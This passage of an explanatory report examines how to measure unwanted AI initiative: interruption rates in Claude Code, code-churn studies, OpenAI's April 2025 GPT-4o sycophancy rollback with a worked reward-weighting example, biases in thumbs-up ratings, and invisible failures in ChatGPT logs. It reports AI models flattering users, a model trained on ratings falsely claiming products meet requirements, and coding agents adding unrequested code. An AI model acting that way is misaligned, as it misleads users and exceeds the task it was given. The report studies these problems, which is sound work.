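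The overall interruption rate also depends on the mix of new and experienced users. If each group accounted for half of all turns, the rate would be 7%. If new sign-ups raised the new users' share to 80%, the rate would fall to 5.8% without any change in the agent, so the drop would not prove that the agent had become less intrusive. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so such a shift could well happen.

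Interruptions are also a weak measure of unwanted initiative because people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Only "excessive" describes initiative. Even if all 17% were about excessive work, and the share were the same for everyone, experienced users would interrupt for that reason in only about 1.5% of turns. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of these may also be cases of unwanted initiative, if the agent had finished the task and kept going.

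Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That isn't strong evidence that they approve, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which often leaves little time to interrupt. In SWE-chat, most objections come after the agent has stopped.

Users seem to examine plans much more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. SWE-chat shows a similar pattern. The step in which Claude Code finishes planning and asks to begin makes up only 0.1% of tool calls, but it is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions may be users declining a plan. Users can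 reject an unwanted addition at this step, before the agent writes it, so there is nothing to delete and the survival rate doesn't change.

Novices are less likely to leave any such record. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of those with everyone else. SWE-chat would miss these sessions, so the ones it includes would come disproportionately from people who know how to correct an agent. That would raise both the survival rate and the amount of pushback.

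Anthropic's expertise ratings can't show whether experts push back more, because the model that assigns them counts correcting Claude as a sign of expertise. Anthropic also can't see whether people later use or discard the code from these sessions.

Anthropic's records of its own staff are more informative because they include a separate measure of success. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged the success, so the figure isn't independent, and the staff may have learned to write better prompts. Even so, the higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because people had stopped checking.

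## Code churn: what rewritten code says about AI assistance

A project's version history keeps growing after the assistant's log ends. Git, the version control system most software projects use, stores which lines each commit added or removed, who made the commit, and when. Companies can calculate code churn from this history for thousands of developers at once, without any access to the assistant.

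### How GitClear counts churn

GitClear, which sells this kind of analysis, counts a line as churned if a developer pushes it to the project's repository and someone reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. If a programmer commits an unwanted ten-line helper function on 1 March, its lines count as churn if it is deleted on 9 March but not if it is deleted on 20 March. If the programmer deletes it before committing, as SWE-chat's developers often did, it never enters the project's history.

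*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) applied this definition to 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. GitClear's rate divides churned lines by all changed lines, including deleted and moved ones. The last column below divides churned lines by new lines only (those GitClear classes as added or copy-pasted).

| Year | Changed lines | Churned lines | GitClear's churn rate | Churned lines per 100 new lines |
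|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23.2 million | 0.77 million | 3.3% | 7.0 |
| 2021 | 36.6 million | 1.33 million | 3.6% | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 41.1 million | 1.63 million | 4.0% | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 53.4 million | 2.95 million | 5.5% | 10.5 |

Churn rose by two thirds on GitClear's measure and by half on the other measure. Most of the rise came in 2023, when many developers were starting to use AI assistants. But the sample also grew, from 497 projects in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, and newer projects where developers work differently could account for some of the change.

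The data don't identify which lines an AI wrote, so Harding and Kloster compared yearly churn with rough estimates of how many developers used AI. They found a correlation of 0.98, but with only four yearly points, almost anything that grew mainly in 2023 would match about as well. They estimated that 30% of developers used AI that year. If those developers wrote 30% of the code and everyone else's churn stayed at 4.0%, the AI users' churn must have been about 9% to produce the overall rate. That is possible, but the study doesn't report their churn separately.

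### The 7.1% was a forecast

GitClear measured churn at 3.3% for 2020. On 16 January 2024, Harding and Kloster published a forecast of 7.1% for that year. People often mistake the forecast for a measurement and say that churn rose from 3.3% to 7.1% with the arrival of AI. Harding and Kloster put the forecast in the same table as the measured years, which probably helped the mistake spread.

To make the forecast, they had an OpenAI model fit a quadratic curve to the figures for 2022 and 2023. Infinitely many quadratic curves pass through two points, and the model's answer included a warning that the method could produce large errors. The result is the same as extending a straight line through the two figures, 5.53 + (5.53 − 3.97) = 7.09%.

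The starting figure has also changed as it has been repeated. The vendor Larridin describes 3.3% as a steady baseline for the years before 2023 and attributes it to GitClear's later study of 211 million lines, but GitClear's 2024 report had already reported churn of 4.0% for 2022.

That later study, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), emphasized duplicated code most. GitClear's 2026 study of 623 million code changes did the same, and found 81% more duplication than before AI. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), Harding said that churn had increased "only somewhat". If the straight-line trend had continued, churn would have passed 10% in 2026, an increase that would be hard to describe that way.

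### Heavy AI users compared with non-users

By late 2025 GitClear could measure AI use directly, using data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) compared 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial teams between September and December 2025. His main measure of output was Diff Delta, GitClear's score for substantive code changes that last.

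GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* summarises the result as heavy AI users producing 4 to 10 times more durable code and 9 times more churn. Taken at face value, this means that for each unit of durable code, heavy users churn between 0.9 times (9/10) and 2.25 times (9/4) as much as non-users, so their relative churn could be either slightly lower or much higher.

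But the two ends of that range belong to different groups of users. The last two rows below are calculated from the weekly averages.

| | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines a week | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Diff Delta a week | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits a week | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Churned lines per commit | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

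The ninefold churn figure is for regular users, who produced about 4 times as much durable output as non-users. Power users had about 14 times the output and 19 times the churn. Per unit of durable output, regular users churned 2.3 times as much as non-users, and power users 1.4 times as much. The 0.9 figure appears only when one group's churn is divided by another group's output. Adjusting for output makes a large difference, reducing the power users' ratio from 19 to 1.4, but both groups still churned more than non-users. The power-user group was small, so its figures are uncertain.

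These ratios don't estimate AI's effect on a developer's code, because developers choose how much to use it. Harding thinks heavy users are more often senior engineers or employees of startups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at large companies. *The AI Multiplier Effect*, by GitClear's research partner GitKraken, acknowledges that nobody directly measured how experienced the developers were.

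People use AI most in weeks when they write a lot of code, and those weeks also produce more churn than weeks spent in meetings. The non-users made 4.3 commits a week, about half of what GitClear considers typical, so they were an unusually inactive comparison group.

Harding also compared developers' output with the same week a year earlier and found that regular users' output had grown by about 25%. If their churn grew at the same rate, they were already churning about 70 lines a week a year earlier, and most of the gap between them and non-users, who churned 9, already existed. A year-on-year comparison of churn would test this. The 25% growth isn't purely an effect of AI, since the developers also gained a year of experience and some were probably already using AI in 2024.

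### Faros AI's 861%

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports that churn across 22,000 developers was 861% higher in the quarters when teams used AI most than in those when they used it least. This 9.6-fold difference is close to GitClear's multiple for regular users, but the two figures don't confirm each other because the studies used different comparisons and measures. GitClear compared weekly counts of recently written lines between different developers. Faros AI compared each team with itself and defined churn as the number of lines deleted in a quarter divided by the number added, however old the deleted lines were. A team that replaces a ten-year-old billing system has high churn by this definition but may have almost none by GitClear's.

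Faros AI's 861% increase can't describe a typical team unless the starting ratio of deleted to added lines was very low. In GitClear's 2023 data, developers deleted about 50 lines for every 100 they added. An 861% increase from there would mean deleting about 480 lines for every 100 added, and the codebase would quickly shrink. A few teams may account for most of the increase. If Faros AI averaged each team's percentage change, and one team in ten went from 1 deleted line per 100 added to 87, the average increase would be 860% even if the other nine teams didn't change.

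Faros AI offers three explanations and says its data can't distinguish between them. Developers may be replacing AI code that turned out to be inadequate, finally cleaning up old systems, or polishing recent work sooner than they used to. GitClear's 2026 study found that changes to code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023, which is some evidence against the idea that developers are cleaning up old systems, though GitClear's customers may differ from Faros AI's.

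Both companies sell software that measures engineering work, so they benefit when managers worry about rework they aren't tracking. Their figures may still be right, and both publish caveats that many people omit when quoting the figures. But much of the underlying code is private, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

Teams revert merged changes less often than they edit them, and more deliberately. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied reverts at a software company that, in June 2025, set its engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) they merged each month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the company took no part in the analysis.

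Developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. Reverts would probably have jumped if AI had added a large amount of code that nobody wanted.

However, the burden on developers can grow even when the shares are stable. In the researchers' model of individual developers, reverts per developer grew by 40% while all pull requests grew by 80%, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth. He, Agarwal and colleagues also call the merge rate "essentially flat", but it fell from 91% to 85%. Because developers opened twice as many pull requests, unmerged ones rose from about 2 per developer each month to between 6 and 7, although some of the newest may still have been waiting when the data ended.

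The study counts pull requests that revert earlier changes but doesn't trace which changes they undid, so it can't show whether the company reverted AI-written changes more often than others. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

Reverts are a particularly poor signal of unwanted additions. If an agent renames a variable as asked and also adds a helper function, few teams would undo the rename to get rid of the function. Someone would delete the function in a later pull request, and the researchers had no line-by-line record of later changes.

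The size of pull requests offers limited evidence about whether agents add unrequested work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, while the number of files in each barely changed. If agents routinely created unrequested files, that number should have risen. The added lines could be extra functions in the requested files or wordier versions of what developers asked for. Faros AI, however, found 60% more files per pull request. It lists agents going beyond the task as one possible reason, and agents updating related files that a person would have missed as another.

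### A causal study of Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how AI adoption affects code. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file with 1,380 that had been developing similarly but hadn't added one. It used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. If complexity rose by 50% among adopters and by 10% in the comparison projects over the same months, the method would attribute roughly 40 percentage points to Cursor. This is valid only if both groups would have developed alike without Cursor. Their trends before adoption were similar, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

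In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely problems rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. Duplication did not clearly change.

Much of this came from the projects having more code. When the researchers allowed for each project's size and recent growth, the effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was still about 9% higher. An agent that adds options and checks nobody requested would raise complexity, and so would one that writes requested code clumsily. The study didn't measure churn. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

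Studies that directly track agent-written code disagree about churn. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Popescu and colleagues that found more churn in agent-written code than in human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) agrees with research that found no such excess, and notes that these studies differ in the unit of code they track, the event they count and how long they track the code. Popescu and colleagues, for example, tracked only the first commit of each pull request, for three weeks. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* (2026) returns to the question of whether agents write "disposable code".

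### What churn can say about initiative

Churn includes unwanted additions along with ordinary revisions, broken code and code rewritten because plans changed. Harding and Kloster described churn in 2024 as code that was incomplete or wrong when its author pushed it. Two years later, Harding wrote that churn was far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code" and listed indecisive product plans among its causes.

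Unwanted additions probably cause only a small part of churn. If overreach caused 10% of churned lines, about its share of the objections that Tang and colleagues studied, doubling the overreach would raise GitClear's 2023 churn rate only from 5.5% to 6.1%. A company could halve its agent's unwanted additions and see no clear change in churn.

Churn also misses some additions because they stay in the code. GitClear's 2026 study found 47% more code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause. Developers probably don't ask for most of this code, but it prevents visible failures, so nobody has a reason to change it within two weeks. As with survival rates, a team that reviews its agent's code carefully can end up looking worse, with higher churn than a team that doesn't.

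### Counting only the lines nobody asked for

A sharper measure would compare requested and unrequested lines within the same change. It needs the user's request as well as the version history. People who don't know what later happened to the code would mark each block of an agent's change as either part of the request or outside it. A line that the requested code needs in order to run counts as part of the request. A program would then follow every line for two weeks and calculate:

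excess churn = (unrequested lines churned ÷ unrequested lines) − (requested lines churned ÷ requested lines)

Both kinds of line come from the same agent, project and developer, and are written under the same deadline. If the customer cancels the feature, the team deletes both, so an ordinary churn rate would jump but the difference between the two kinds' churn rates would hardly change.

Suppose two agents each write 1,000 requested and 200 unrequested lines across many changes.

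| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requested lines churned | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |
| Unrequested lines churned | 50 of 200 (25%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| All lines churned | 130 of 1,200 (10.8%) | 130 of 1,200 (10.8%) |
| Excess churn | 17 points | 0.2 points |

GitClear's method would rate the agents equally. But developers removed or rewrote 34 more of Agent A's unrequested lines than they would have if the rate had matched that of its requested lines, which suggests that Agent A should add less. Agent B's unrequested and requested lines were removed or rewritten at about the same rate, so its developers would gain more from better code than from fewer additions.

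The comparison should match similar kinds of code, because an unrequested test or comment may naturally change less often than a requested function. It should also separate deletion from rewriting, because a developer who rewrites an unrequested function probably wanted something like it, while one who deletes it without replacing it probably didn't. People are also less likely to read code they didn't ask for, so churn may be low only because nobody read the code. Counting only files that someone edited again during the two weeks would reduce this problem, though a person can edit one part of a file without reading the rest.

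Labelling would be the hard part, because overreach and misunderstanding often overlap. Labellers could mark doubtful blocks as unclear, and the researchers could report the result with and without those blocks. SWE-chat would be a good place to try this because its projects are public, so anyone can follow what happened to the lines after the commit.

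## GPT-4o in April 2025: when thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI

Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, while churn takes two weeks to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on thumbs-up ratings. The update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is false or bad for them.

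### From release to rollback

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two reports, the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

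The model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for this investigation.

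### How a new reward can tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

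Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are:

frank reply: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.5w = 1 − 0.5w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher when 0.8w > 0.4, so when w is more than 0.5.

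| Weight of the thumbs reward | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Other changes can lower this 50% limit. Suppose the thumbs reward has a weight of 40%, so the frank reply still wins. A change to memory then lets the model work personal details into its praise. These details make the flattering reply look more helpful, so the primary reward gives it 0.8 instead of 0.6, and it wins by 0.84 to 0.80. Engineers who tested each change separately would have approved both, because the frank reply wins with the thumbs reward alone and also wins, by 1.0 to 0.8, with the memory change alone. OpenAI hasn't said that memory worked this way. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

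*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's preferences into rewards for training a model. Training harder on a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30 of a model's 100 replies are flattering, including 15 of the 20 highest-scoring ones, training will push the model towards flattery. This can happen even if flattering replies score lower on average, so engineers who compare only the averages might miss the risk.

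OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Neither of its reports gives the reward weights or compares versions of the model trained with one change left out, which would show how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI's teams had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

The thumbs reward probably doesn't fully explain the sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI had released that version in late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain what happened in March. OpenAI's two reports also leave it a little unclear how new the reward was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models,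 while the second describes an additional reward. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), commenting on the second report in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, checked for safety problems, had experts chat with the model and ran a small A/B test. The April update generally did well on the fixed tests, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users, and the one it released, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day.

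But the A/B test wasn't an independent check on the thumbs reward, because it also relied partly on thumbs ratings. If users rate flattery too generously, training on their ratings produces more of it, and an A/B test that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage, which can have the same fault, since someone who enjoys flattery has a reason to return. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the result is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

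OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A basic test could count how often a model agrees with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, an example from *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025). A single test isn't enough. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) checks whether a model changes its answer when the user disputes it, whether it sides with the user's stated opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image by validating feelings or avoiding direct advice. The April model's worst behavior was of the last kind, which an arithmetic test would miss.

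Some expert testers did report that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says these testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users in over-the-top language and was too eager to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because the user data looked good, a decision it later called wrong.

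Users complained within two days about a model that A/B testers had liked. One possible reason is that flattery is hard to recognise in a single conversation. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it until they see ChatGPT praise many other people's ideas in the same words. People in the A/B test mostly saw only their own conversations, but after the release users could compare responses with each other. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and an average rating can rise even if a minority strongly dislikes a change.

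### What a thumbs rating leaves out

Most users never rate a reply, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people get a flattering reply, which pleases 600 and annoys 400. If 5% of the pleased users and 2% of the annoyed ones rate it, the log will contain 30 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, or 79% approval, even though only 60% of the users were pleased. A company could reduce this bias by asking randomly chosen users for a rating.

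Users also tend to rate a reply at once, before they know how the advice turned out. A user may dislike frank criticism of a business plan even if it saves them a lot of money the next year. Asking the same user again later would help, but a larger random sample wouldn't.

Users usually rate a single reply without seeing alternatives, so they can't know what a franker model would have written. The rating also covers only that reply, but a compliment that is harmless once may do harm if the model repeats it every day for months. Side-by-side comparisons show an alternative, but users still choose before seeing the effects of either reply.

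The hardest problem is harm that users don't notice. Someone who still believes false praise a year later will still approve of it, so even a rating collected then won't reveal the mistake. Finding it takes evidence beyond the user's opinion, such as whether a business the assistant praised made money.

Users are also rating replies about themselves. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A paid rater has no stake in a stranger's business plan, so may find it easier to prefer a frank reply.

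### Ratings compared with later outcomes

The best evidence on this from real conversations comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude chatbot had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A version of Claude judged whether each conversation had *disempowerment potential*, meaning that it could have led the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues were persecuting them, or write a whole message to an ex-partner for the user to send.

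The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret after sending a message. They then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Type of harm | Conversations where it could happen | Conversations where it seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Above average | Below average |
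| Actions that don't fit the user's values | Above average | Below average |

This is what one would expect if people rate what they have noticed. Users who regretted a message Claude had drafted gave poor ratings, while those who adopted a false belief generally didn't know it was false and stayed satisfied.

But the reversal in the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. No user rated the same conversation twice, so the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The researchers also identified harm partly from expressions of regret. People who write "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to give a thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly result from how the category was defined. The false-belief row doesn't have this problem. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings apply to whole conversations and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

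Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the rated data over the year, but that may be due more to who was rating than to a real increase. As models improve, fewer people give a thumbs-down for basic mistakes, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common in overall use.

A company can train on human preferences without copying all of this bias. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which predict which reply people would prefer and whose predictions serve as a reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the sets grew, so using the preference model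 made such replies neither more common nor less. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may be why it didn't reproduce the bias in the raw ratings.

Experiments can show whether agreeable replies cause higher ratings, which the Anthropic data can't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a version that affirmed their behaviour or one that didn't. Those who got the affirming version rated its replies 9% higher in quality, were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second, 804 people read replies to an imaginary person's dilemma. Those who read affirming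 replies again rated them 9% higher in quality, and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions in a single session, so their participants might have changed their minds the next day. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and more understanding, and they felt better after the conversations. Yet they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the three weeks, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and the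 researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Participants spent as much time with other people as before.

The higher ratings didn't fade. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on, so asking them about the chatbot again at the end wouldn't have revealed any harm. The researchers found the drop only because they also asked about participants' social lives. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret following advice, but not when they stay happy with bad advice.

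In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

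*RLHS* (2025) tested what happens when a model trains on immediate ratings. In a marketplace task, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real benefit to customers fell and eventually became negative. The model learned to falsely describe products as meeting customers' requirements, such as a screen having 8K resolution. When the ratings took simulated consequences into account, the model disclosed such shortcomings and the gap between satisfaction and benefit shrank. This supports asking for ratings later, at least where customers soon find out the truth, as they can with a screen's resolution. It is much harder to check whether an apology would have saved a friendship.

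### What OpenAI has changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and let some volunteers try certain models before release. These promises address its mistake in April, when it gave good metrics more weight than testers' unease. OpenAI will still have to rely on judgement, because it gave no rule for how much unease should stop a launch.

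OpenAI also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better, while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

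The A/B figures come from a random sample of replies, so they don't depend on who chose to give a rating. But a model trained against a sycophancy score can learn to avoid what the scorer detects while keeping subtler flattery. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method to measure the improvement. An average can also hide where the problem is concentrated. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, both above the overall rate.

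OpenAI still uses people's behavior to train GPT-5's *router*, the software that decides which model should answer. It trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer, along with measured correctness. Later changes addressed more serious harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%, and the company created new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

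Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5, the less flattering model, was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it looks at whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, but HH had also done well on that measure.

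### From flattery to unrequested work

The GPT-4o case is about agreeable replies, and most of the evidence above is about personal advice. Both differ from unwanted initiative such as adding a helper function nobody requested. In most of the conversations in Anthropic's study, people asked Claude for a verdict or a script, so Claude was doing what they wanted. The closest thing to initiative in the GPT-4o case is the testers' complaint that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, which users presumably hadn't asked for.

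The same problem could still affect coding agents. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to rename a variable, and it also adds tests, a helper function and a summary of its work. The programmer reads the summary, is impressed by the effort and gives a thumbs-up. A week later, a colleague spends half an hour working out why the helper function exists before removing it. If the company trains on the thumbs-up, it rewards the agent for the extra work without accounting for the colleague's lost time.

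This is an inference, because none of the studies above tested unrequested work, and there are reasons to doubt it holds in general. Almost everyone likes a compliment, but many developers dislike extra code as soon as they see it. Tang and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both found unrequested changes among the things developers objected to. When developers notice an addition and have to deal with it immediately, thumbs ratings may already discourage it. The ratings are more likely to mislead when the addition looks impressive or the developer hasn't read it.

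To measure both effects, a company could randomly give developers either an agent that does only what they ask or one that also adds whatever seems useful, then have them rate it immediately and again two weeks later. If the second agent got better ratings at first and worse ones later, immediate ratings would be encouraging unwanted work, as they encouraged flattery. If it got worse ratings both times, immediate ratings would already be discouraging that work. Some developers still wouldn't have looked at the additions after two weeks, so the company should also ask a colleague to read each change and mark anything the team doesn't want.

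## Costs that usage logs miss, and how to estimate them

A colleague who reviews a change may find unwanted additions that the developer never complained about. Measuring how common these silent failures are requires judging the assistant's work without relying on the user's reaction. Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried this in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* with 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

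### Failures without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for instance by correcting the answer or repeating the request, and invisible if the user gives no sign that anything went wrong. They found failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 12% had only visible failures, 9% had both kinds, and 79% had only invisible ones, which a company would have missed if it looked only for user reactions.

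They sorted the failures that users didn't flag into eight categories, and a conversation can belong to several. The first three in the table were the most common.

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and doesn't complain |
| Silent mismatch | The AI plausibly answers a question the user didn't ask |
| Confidence trap | The AI confidently gives false information and the user accepts it |
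| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal, sometimes because the AI adds unrequested content |
| Death spiral | The AI keeps giving much the same answer despite corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts itself without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user spots a problem, but they fix only part of it |
| Mystery failure | No other category fits |

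Language models made these judgements. Three of them tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, without the conversation, and decided whether the conversation had failed and how. GPT-5.4 made the same decision from the same reports 94% of the time. When both models worked from the conversations alone, they agreed 86% of the time. Two models reading the same short report have less to disagree about, so the 94% is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations to develop the categories, but they didn't test the final labels against human ones.

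The 79% also depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain in a later one. Among failures in longer conversations, 50% were invisible. The 79% and 50% rates together imply that at least 73% of the invisible failures came from conversations with a single user message. Some of those users may have noticed the problem and left, and others may have got what they needed. For an assistant that people use over many turns, such as a coding agent, 50% is the better starting point.

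The models had particular trouble recognising unrequested content. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.32 for drift and only 0.10 for the tag "over-delivered". When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the original single-message prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the share of replies tagged as over-delivering rose from 17.2% to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well add more unrequested content, but the tag is too unreliable to establish this. Most of the newer models' failures were also invisible, but no user saw these replies, so nobody could have objected.

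### Time that developers misjudge

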